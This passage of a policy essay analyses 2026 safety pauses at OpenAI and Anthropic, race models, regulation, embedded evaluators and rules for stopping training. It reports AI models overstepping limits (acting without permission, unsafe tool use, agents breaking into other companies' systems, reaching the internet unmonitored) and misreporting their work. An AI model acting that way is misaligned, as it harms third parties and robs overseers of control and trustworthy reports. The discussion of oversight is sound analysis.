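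OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company still released GPT-6 Astra, although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

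On 28 September, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI will still build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so the company lost a launch and some reinforcement learning but kept the results of pretraining.

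GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an assistant that ignores their limits and then lies about it. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, which weakens the decision as evidence that the company will slow down against its commercial interests. GPT-6 Astra was a harder test, because it worked well and doubts about its safety were unresolved. OpenAI delayed it by weeks and then released it.

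### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic slowed down in the summer too, but did not say so until the start of September. After the break-ins it had reported in July, it stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and paused outside companies' hacking tests of those models. Most of the training had resumed by the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

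On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment by January. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

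The 14-day waiting period applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, staff may use the model for safety work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period.

| Start, 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | Until June | Use by its own staff |
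| July | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Other training |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training jobs and tests |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | Smaller training jobs and tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Work with weaker models |
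| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Later models from the same base |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Sales of existing models |
| November | Anthropic | Capability research with each new frontier model | 14 days | Safety work with it, and all work with older models |

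Every row concerns either OpenAI or Anthropic, and both disclosed during the year that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI slowed down only after an incident or a worrying test result. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but asked the labs to act "proactively" next time. Anthropic had begun holding Mythos back months before the break-ins came to light. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. By his account, the pretraining delay was not a response to an incident either.

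### The pressure to keep going

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

The US lead over China may be larger than public models suggest, because American labs hold their best models back for longer before release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual seven-month estimate for this reason. It attributes the lead mainly to computing power. The top US labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs.

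American competitors put more immediate pressure on a lab that slows down. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". If Google keeps releasing models at that pace, it could ship several more while Anthropic waits to begin training one.

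Delaying a release also costs a lab revenue. Yicai reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, which is about $1.25 billion a week. If a new model raised sales by 10%, an invented figure, releasing it six weeks late would lose the company about $750 million in revenue. The loss might be far larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

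OpenAI slowed down when it was in a weaker financial position than Anthropic. Its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Yicai reported that some investors were disappointed with these results. If OpenAI had cared only about catching up, it would have had good reason to keep training.

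Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. Its shares fell below their $83 listing price in the week before Amodei's essay. On the day he published it, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. It is unclear how much of the rise the essay caused, but there is no sign that investors punished the company for the delay.

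### Whether outsiders can trust a pause

Tech Trenches makes a detailed case against Anthropic's announcement. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and nobody outside it will see pretraining begin in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to begin. In the meantime, Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

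A lab could also present an ordinary gap in its schedule as a pause. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage of training. The question is reasonable because, according to METR's findings, Anthropic's new models normally come about six weeks apart.

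Yicai quotes readers who had similar doubts about OpenAI and suspected that a safety pause could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would not be able to tell whether a lab had paused for safety or because a run had gone badly.

The best evidence that Anthropic slowed down comes from its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares. In the prospectus, dated 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It listed losing ground to competitors among the risks of such measures. Tech Trenches treats the prospectus as proof that the November announcement was old news, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

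Outsiders can't check the 14-day rule in the same way. Anthropic decides whether a project counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will log which jobs use a new model during the two weeks. A team could use the model to design better training tasks and describe the project as alignment research. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line thezvi calls conclusive in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

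Steven Adler, who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the labs need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. He also thought they had not yet used the extra time to build some serious preventive controls.

### How much time the pauses buy

Even a genuine pause may do little to delay dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland used it to compare Anthropic's measures with what would happen without them.

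In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so research loses about 5% to 7% of the progress it would have made in those six weeks. The loss is small because Anthropic delays only one training run. Staff keep finding better methods with smaller experiments, and they can use those methods in the January run. The model trained in January should therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started training in November, and the models after it may arrive almost on time.

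Amodei accepts part of this. In a note to his essay, he writes that the smaller-scale research will recover some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He and Lifland are also talking about different dates. Amodei means the date of Anthropic's next model, which could easily slip by six weeks, while Lifland means the date when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on several generations of models.

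Anthropic is also using the pretraining delay to set up computing clusters that better protect the model's weights, a purpose Lifland's number does not measure. If the clusters are ready before training starts, the weights will be harder to steal for the model's whole life, even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only three days.

A waiting period slows research more because it applies to every new model. Normally, a lab can use each improved model immediately to help build the next one. With a 14-day wait, the lab always does its capability research with models that are at least two weeks old. The slowdown depends on how much better the newest model is than the one it replaces. If AI doubles a lab's research speed every seven months, a lab using two-week-old models would work about 4% more slowly than one using the newest. If the doubling took one month, the same wait would slow the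 lab by about 28%.

These doubling times are invented, but they show why a lab loses more progress during a waiting period of the same length as AI improves. Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and the second is an AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
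|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

As a rule of thumb, a waiting period delays full automation of AI research by about its own length and office automation by nearly twice that. Häggström's ceiling of 84 days for the 14-day rule is higher because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. In Lifland's model, researchers keep working with older AI models, and the lab loses only the extra help the newest one would have given.

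Lifland describes the estimates for the longer waiting period as medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A lab that could release many small updates without triggering the rule would slow down less.

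Lifland's group wants much stronger measures, so it has some incentive to find that Anthropic's steps achieve little. But Lifland calls the 14-day period "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer ones, and it does better in his numbers than the pretraining delay, which got most of the headlines.

### A model of rivals who skimp on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use game theory to study when competing teams neglect safety. Each team in their model has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s builds powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety level.

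A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins safely if e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The follower can win only if it chooses a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. Cutting safety is therefore worthwhile for the follower when

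s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which means s > Δ ÷ e

The leader can safely choose a level of care of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. If it takes more care than that, the follower has a reason to cut corners and overtake it.

To apply this to 2026, suppose full safety takes 12 months, the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The table shows how many months the leader can spend on safety before a rival has a reason to overtake it.

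| Lead over the nearest rival | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a three-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can spend six months on safety because the follower also chooses to spend three. The follower could win by spending less, but the added danger would outweigh the benefit of winning.

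US labs have short leads over each other, so how long they can slow down depends heavily on how much they mind losing to one another. They have a longer lead over China, but Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first implies an enmity close to 1. If China were the only competitor, the formula would allow the leading US lab to slow down for 6 to 12 months. Competition among US labs shortens that time unless they trust each other.

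Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. They were surprised to find that teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A lab that learns its competitor is only a week behind has a reason to drop nearly all its precautions. Publishing capability measurements, such as Pachocki's perplexity scores, can therefore lead labs to take more risks unless they also agree on limits.

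### How well the race model fits 2026

In the model, only the winner's carelessness causes harm, and only at the end of the race. In 2026 OpenAI caused harm during the race and faced consequences almost at once. It had to stop training, and California is now suing it. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. These consequences give each lab a reason to be careful regardless of who wins.

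The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety work improves the product. Training GPT-6.1 Astra's successors to report honestly on their work should help OpenAI sell them. The assumption fits waiting periods and weight security much better, since customers get nothing new from either in the short run.

Real labs can react to each other, unlike teams in the model, which choose their safety levels once. Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own, and Nolan thinks the two now seem to be competing over which looks more attentive to safety. That supports Amodei's Race to the Top, although OpenAI's example can't have caused most of Anthropic's pauses, which had begun before OpenAI disclosed its own.

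The assumption that fits worst is that every team judges the risks the same way. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the post by StanislavKrym, defends Anthropic with the example of a lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first but only 60% if someone else does. By its own estimates, that lab would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

The bet changes if stopping might persuade others to stop. Suppose that a pause by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and let q be the probability that one lab's pause brings the others along. Stopping is then the better choice when

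95% × q + 60% × (1 − q) > 80%

which means that q has to be above 57%. A lab with such beliefs should be reluctant to stop alone but keen on an agreement. This is close to Anthropic's actual position, so its calls for others to slow down aren't necessarily insincere.

Several labs can each believe that they are the careful one and must stay ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic each think they are 20 points safer than the other, both will refuse to stop for the same reason, and at least one of them is wrong. This belief therefore keeps the race going even when no lab wants to be reckless.

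### Staff who left or were dismissed

Decisions to hold a model back start with employees who are willing to report bad results, so how a lab treats those employees is also evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and called the company's culture broken, according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its pauses support the claim that it slows down, but they don't show whether it does so often enough or soon enough. Robinson was better placed than outsiders to judge that.

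In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this account. Companies have legitimate reasons to punish leaks, and outsiders haven't seen the evidence on either side, so they can conclude little about why OpenAI acted. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees hesitate to take a worrying test result to an outside evaluator.

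The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary. Jain's team found serious faults in the model weeks before its planned launch, and the company cancelled the launch. This shows that staff could still stop a release in September, but not that they would report a similar problem after the October dismissals.

### Telling a costly pause from a cheap one

A lab could make its claims about pausing much more credible by giving an outside evaluator its training and release schedule in advance. The evaluator would keep the schedule confidential and later confirm how far each date had moved and why. Without a record of the original dates, even an honest lab can't prove that it gave anything up. The same evaluator could check the log of every job that used a new model during its 14-day wait, and review a sample of the exempt projects to judge whether they were really safety work.

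Anthropic's January decision will be a useful test. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before then and Anthropic still extends its delay because its security isn't ready, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic slows down only when it has little to lose. If Anthropic starts on time, an evaluator would need to confirm that it had met its security and alignment goals.

A lab could partly test Lifland's estimates by giving some capability teams each new model at once, making similar teams wait 14 days, and comparing their progress over several models. If the waiting teams fell only a few percent behind, the rule would be slowing the lab only slightly and gaining little time. The waiting teams should lose more progress with each new model if AI is speeding up research as much as Lifland's group expects. The lab could repeat the trial with a 60-day wait to learn how much more a longer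 wait would slow it, before any law required one.

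## The institutions that contained development would need

A lab that imposes a waiting period on itself can also drop it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to write labs' voluntary commitments into law, because he thinks a single company backing out is enough to endanger the public. Lifland's group also wants governments to be able to stop a lab, but would rather limit the computing power labs use for research than have officials judge how safe a model is. The Institute for Progress would prepare now and hold labs back only if their research crossed a danger threshold. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because he says China might otherwise catch up.

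None of the plans for holding labs back would work if outsiders couldn't find out what a lab was doing.

### What the state laws require

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The plan must cover models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that such a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

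*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since followed California's example. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger.

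Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs better evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement. The incident rules look weak. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical incident require a death or an injury, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

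Quarterly summaries are also slow. At Anthropic's recent rate of a new model every six weeks, a summary could describe a model the company had already replaced twice. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its July sales rate of $65 billion a year.

Companies can also read the law narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with SB 53 and the EU's rules, covers released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases". Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a lab will write one version for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

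### The research exemption in Europe

The EU deals with internal use mainly through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, the code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report their safeguards and any remaining risk.

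The Act's penalties are much bigger than California's. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion.

Lawyers disagree about whether these powers extend to models that never leave the lab. The Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). The exemption applies to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. On a plain reading, it covers the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were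 research models that OpenAI never planned to release.

The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The Commission could argue that the agents' attacks on real companies were such testing, but OpenAI never intended its agents to leave the laboratory.

The Commission has a better argument about internal deployment. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code behind ChatGPT or Claude doesn't fit that description well. The exemption could therefore cover training and testing while daily use by staff remained subject to the law. That would leave a large gap,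 since the break-ins at both companies happened during testing.

In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These would probably produce the first official interpretation of the exemption.

### What labs could disclose

The laws require reports on internal use but let the companies decide much of what the reports contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes four categories of information: what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and who makes the decisions. The paper weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each category. Its framework would apply to both public documents and the private periodic reports that regulators receive.

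Disclosing in detail how a lab uses its models may teach competitors to do the same. Anthropic gave this reason for cutting METR's report on its research speed. But outsiders need information about usage most, since it shows how much of the lab's own work a model could affect. Private reports to the government would solve part of this problem if the government could keep them secret and had people who understood them.

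Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, designed a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. They want companies to file a new one whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument for why the deployment is safe. That would fix the problem with quarterly summaries. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and this standard would have required the report at the start of that period. Companies would tell regulators in confidence about signs that an employee might misuse a model.

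Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't easily game. He praises the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish now, which often contain facts embarrassing to the company. But they are useful because the two companies respect the spirit of the exercise, and he wouldn't expect this of every lab.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone therefore has to check the reports. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but lawmakers are still learning how evaluators work, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

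Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally share such details after an internal check when there is a strong enough reason.

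Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR can publish its findings without permission, though Anthropic can require cuts in a few narrow categories that it set in advance, and only in those. METR can say publicly that a cut went too far. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

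METR said that the redactions in its November report, which came from an earlier, separate arrangement, included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, as thezvi reports. The embedded team's first report will show whether the new redaction categories are really narrow.

Altman promised employee-like access to OpenAI in September, but the four agreements that followed in November were much more limited. The assessors can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research,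 Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo's team of six has four months to evaluate OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that stay inside the company. METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed. thezvi notes that the main reason to embed an evaluator is to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments,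 and none of the four evaluators will do that at OpenAI.

Giving an outsider access to Slack could matter a great deal. In May, some OpenAI staff noticed early signs of the July incident. An outsider who could read staff conversations, and whose only job was to look for trouble, might have connected those signs.

The other limit is the number of evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic's staff receive about 50 high-priority cases each week. If each recheck took two hours, six evaluators would spend 100 of their combined 240 weekly working hours on those cases alone, before examining any training runs.

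Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators.

### The White House Accord

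An agreement with the Trump administration covers more of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro.

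The auditors will arrive a month before the standards, so at first they may have to measure each company against its own rules. The Accord is voluntary and the companies will choose their own auditors, but it could produce the first comparable information about Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose safety spending is much harder to see than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

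An auditor under the Accord can report a problem but can't make a company fix it.

### Who could stop a training run

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law giving a government agency this power. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out all five, and the right-hand column compares them with the situation in December 2026.

| Principle | What the law would do | What exists now |
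|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Require one whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and make it disclose serious incidents | State and EU reporting rules; Anthropic has started doing such assessments |
| Testing and audits | Have agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let the government block a release, a training run or internal use | Tests that companies arrange themselves |
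| Embedded evaluators | Give them roughly an employee's access | Six METR staff at Anthropic; narrower pilots at OpenAI |
| Waiting period | Keep a much more capable model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | Anthropic's 14-day trial |
| Safety standards that rise with capability | Let the agency block models that pass a threshold without matching safeguards | No agreed thresholds |

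The waiting period follows from Amodei's view of recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, labs have used AI for years on mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, models might one day build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. A ban would require deciding exactly where on that range the danger begins, whereas a waiting period only gives people time to study each new model before it helps build the next.

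The power to block training would be the biggest change. Amodei wants it to follow a well-defined process, to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions. The hard part is making those decisions quickly enough. At Anthropic's recent rate, a lab that could keep training during a three-month review would train two more models before the review ended. If the lab had to wait, the agency would in effect be licensing every run, and delays could stop the industry by accident. Amodei's outline doesn't specify which rule would apply.

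Lifland supports the power to block but thinks officials can't avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He accepts such judgements because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, objects that nobody can enforce the rule until the capability measures it relies on are ready. He says Amodei concedes they are still in development.

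An agency would also need staff who could argue with the labs' experts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. A 6% safety share costs Anthropic roughly $720 million a year in compute alone, so the center would have about an eighth of that.

Amodei would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that followed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to thezvi, companies that slow down in response to a law or a lawsuit have no antitrust problem, so a law could also solve a problem that voluntary plans can't.

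Congress has passed nothing like this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to try once they control both chambers in January, although the White House may oppose them. Until then, an outsider's best chance of stopping a training run is in court, as Florida's attorney general is trying to do with OpenAI.

### What should trigger a stop

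An agency with the power to block a run would still need a rule for when to use it.

**Safety cases.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The guidelines ask labs to clean up training tasks that reward cheating, limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, and hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also recommend storing records of what agents did where nobody can edit them, but don't cover internal or external deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that developers could use safety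 cases to decide about internal deployment too.

The obvious way to game a safety case is to focus on the risks that have good answers. The people who write the case choose the evidence, and they usually want the run to go ahead. thezvi worries that labs will list known dangers and treat the list as complete. Even an honest safety case can be wrong, as OpenAI's was in September about whether the model could reach the internet.

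**Compute caps.** Lifland's group prefers caps on research compute because an auditor can count chips without deciding whether a model is safe. Labs could relabel capability work, as Westover and Sheffield warn. A lab could also comply perfectly and outgrow the cap, if the cap is a percentage. Take Dean and Larsen's example, which cuts capability research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, and suppose the lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expected of Anthropic in 2026. After t years the lab has as many chips on capability research as before the cap when

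20% × 4^t = 66%

which gives t ≈ 0.86, or about ten months. The lab would still be slower than it would have been without the cap. A regulator who wanted to hold research at a fixed size would have to limit the number of chips.

**Thresholds with reallocation.** Under IFP's plan, the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and how much of each is too much. Past those limits, the government would give labs incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, defences for society, or wider use of existing AI. IFP accepts that progress might still be much faster than today. Labs might resist this plan less than the others, since serving more customers earns money.

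The outcome then depends on how the government measures the threshold, and existing measurements already conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup as of August. METR and Anthropic also disagreed over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A lab that didn't want to move its chips could choose the measure that showed less acceleration, or split one large automated project into several smaller ones.

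| Trigger | What makes the lab stop | Who has to judge | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | It can't show that the run is acceptably safe | Company leaders or a regulator | Argue only about the risks it can answer |
| Compute cap | Its capability research reaches the limit | An auditor who reads records of jobs | Relabel jobs, or buy more chips under a percentage cap |
| Threshold with reallocation | Automated research passes a set level | Whoever takes the measurement | Choose a lenient measure, or divide the work |

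The three rules also guard against different dangers. A compute cap would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because a hacking test uses few chips and counts as safety work. A safety case might have, since a reviewer who asked whether the monitors were running would have learned that they weren't. But a compute cap would slow even a lab that writes good safety cases quickly, which a safety case requirement would not do. Someone worried about both accidents and speed would want both rules.

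### Authority inside the company

A government that reviews a run every few weeks can't react to an alert at three in the morning, so staff need permission in advance to respond themselves.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists these leaders as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In their performance reviews, leaders in charge of a run would also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI has since set up its training systems to stop a job when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

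All these veto holders are executives of the same company, under pressure to ship the same model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety decisions, but OpenAI writes only that the committee "may" review particular decisions. thezvi would have labs treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it, because such attempts are the best early warning a lab gets.

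Staff who disagree with the executives need another way to raise their concerns. SB 53, as enacted, bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But it mainly protects staff whose job is to handle such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. IFP wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections covering automated AI research. METR proposed in October that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. OpenAI requires Apollo to involve the company when an unapproved employee makes contact, which works against this, particularly after the dismissals of three safety researchers that month.

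### Lessons from reactors and aircraft

The nuclear industry has solved a version of this problem. American reactors have automatic systems that shut them down within seconds, and operators have the authority to shut them down without asking the owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. A plant with a few reactors of a known design has at least a third as many permanent inspectors as Anthropic has evaluators, and the inspectors work for the government.

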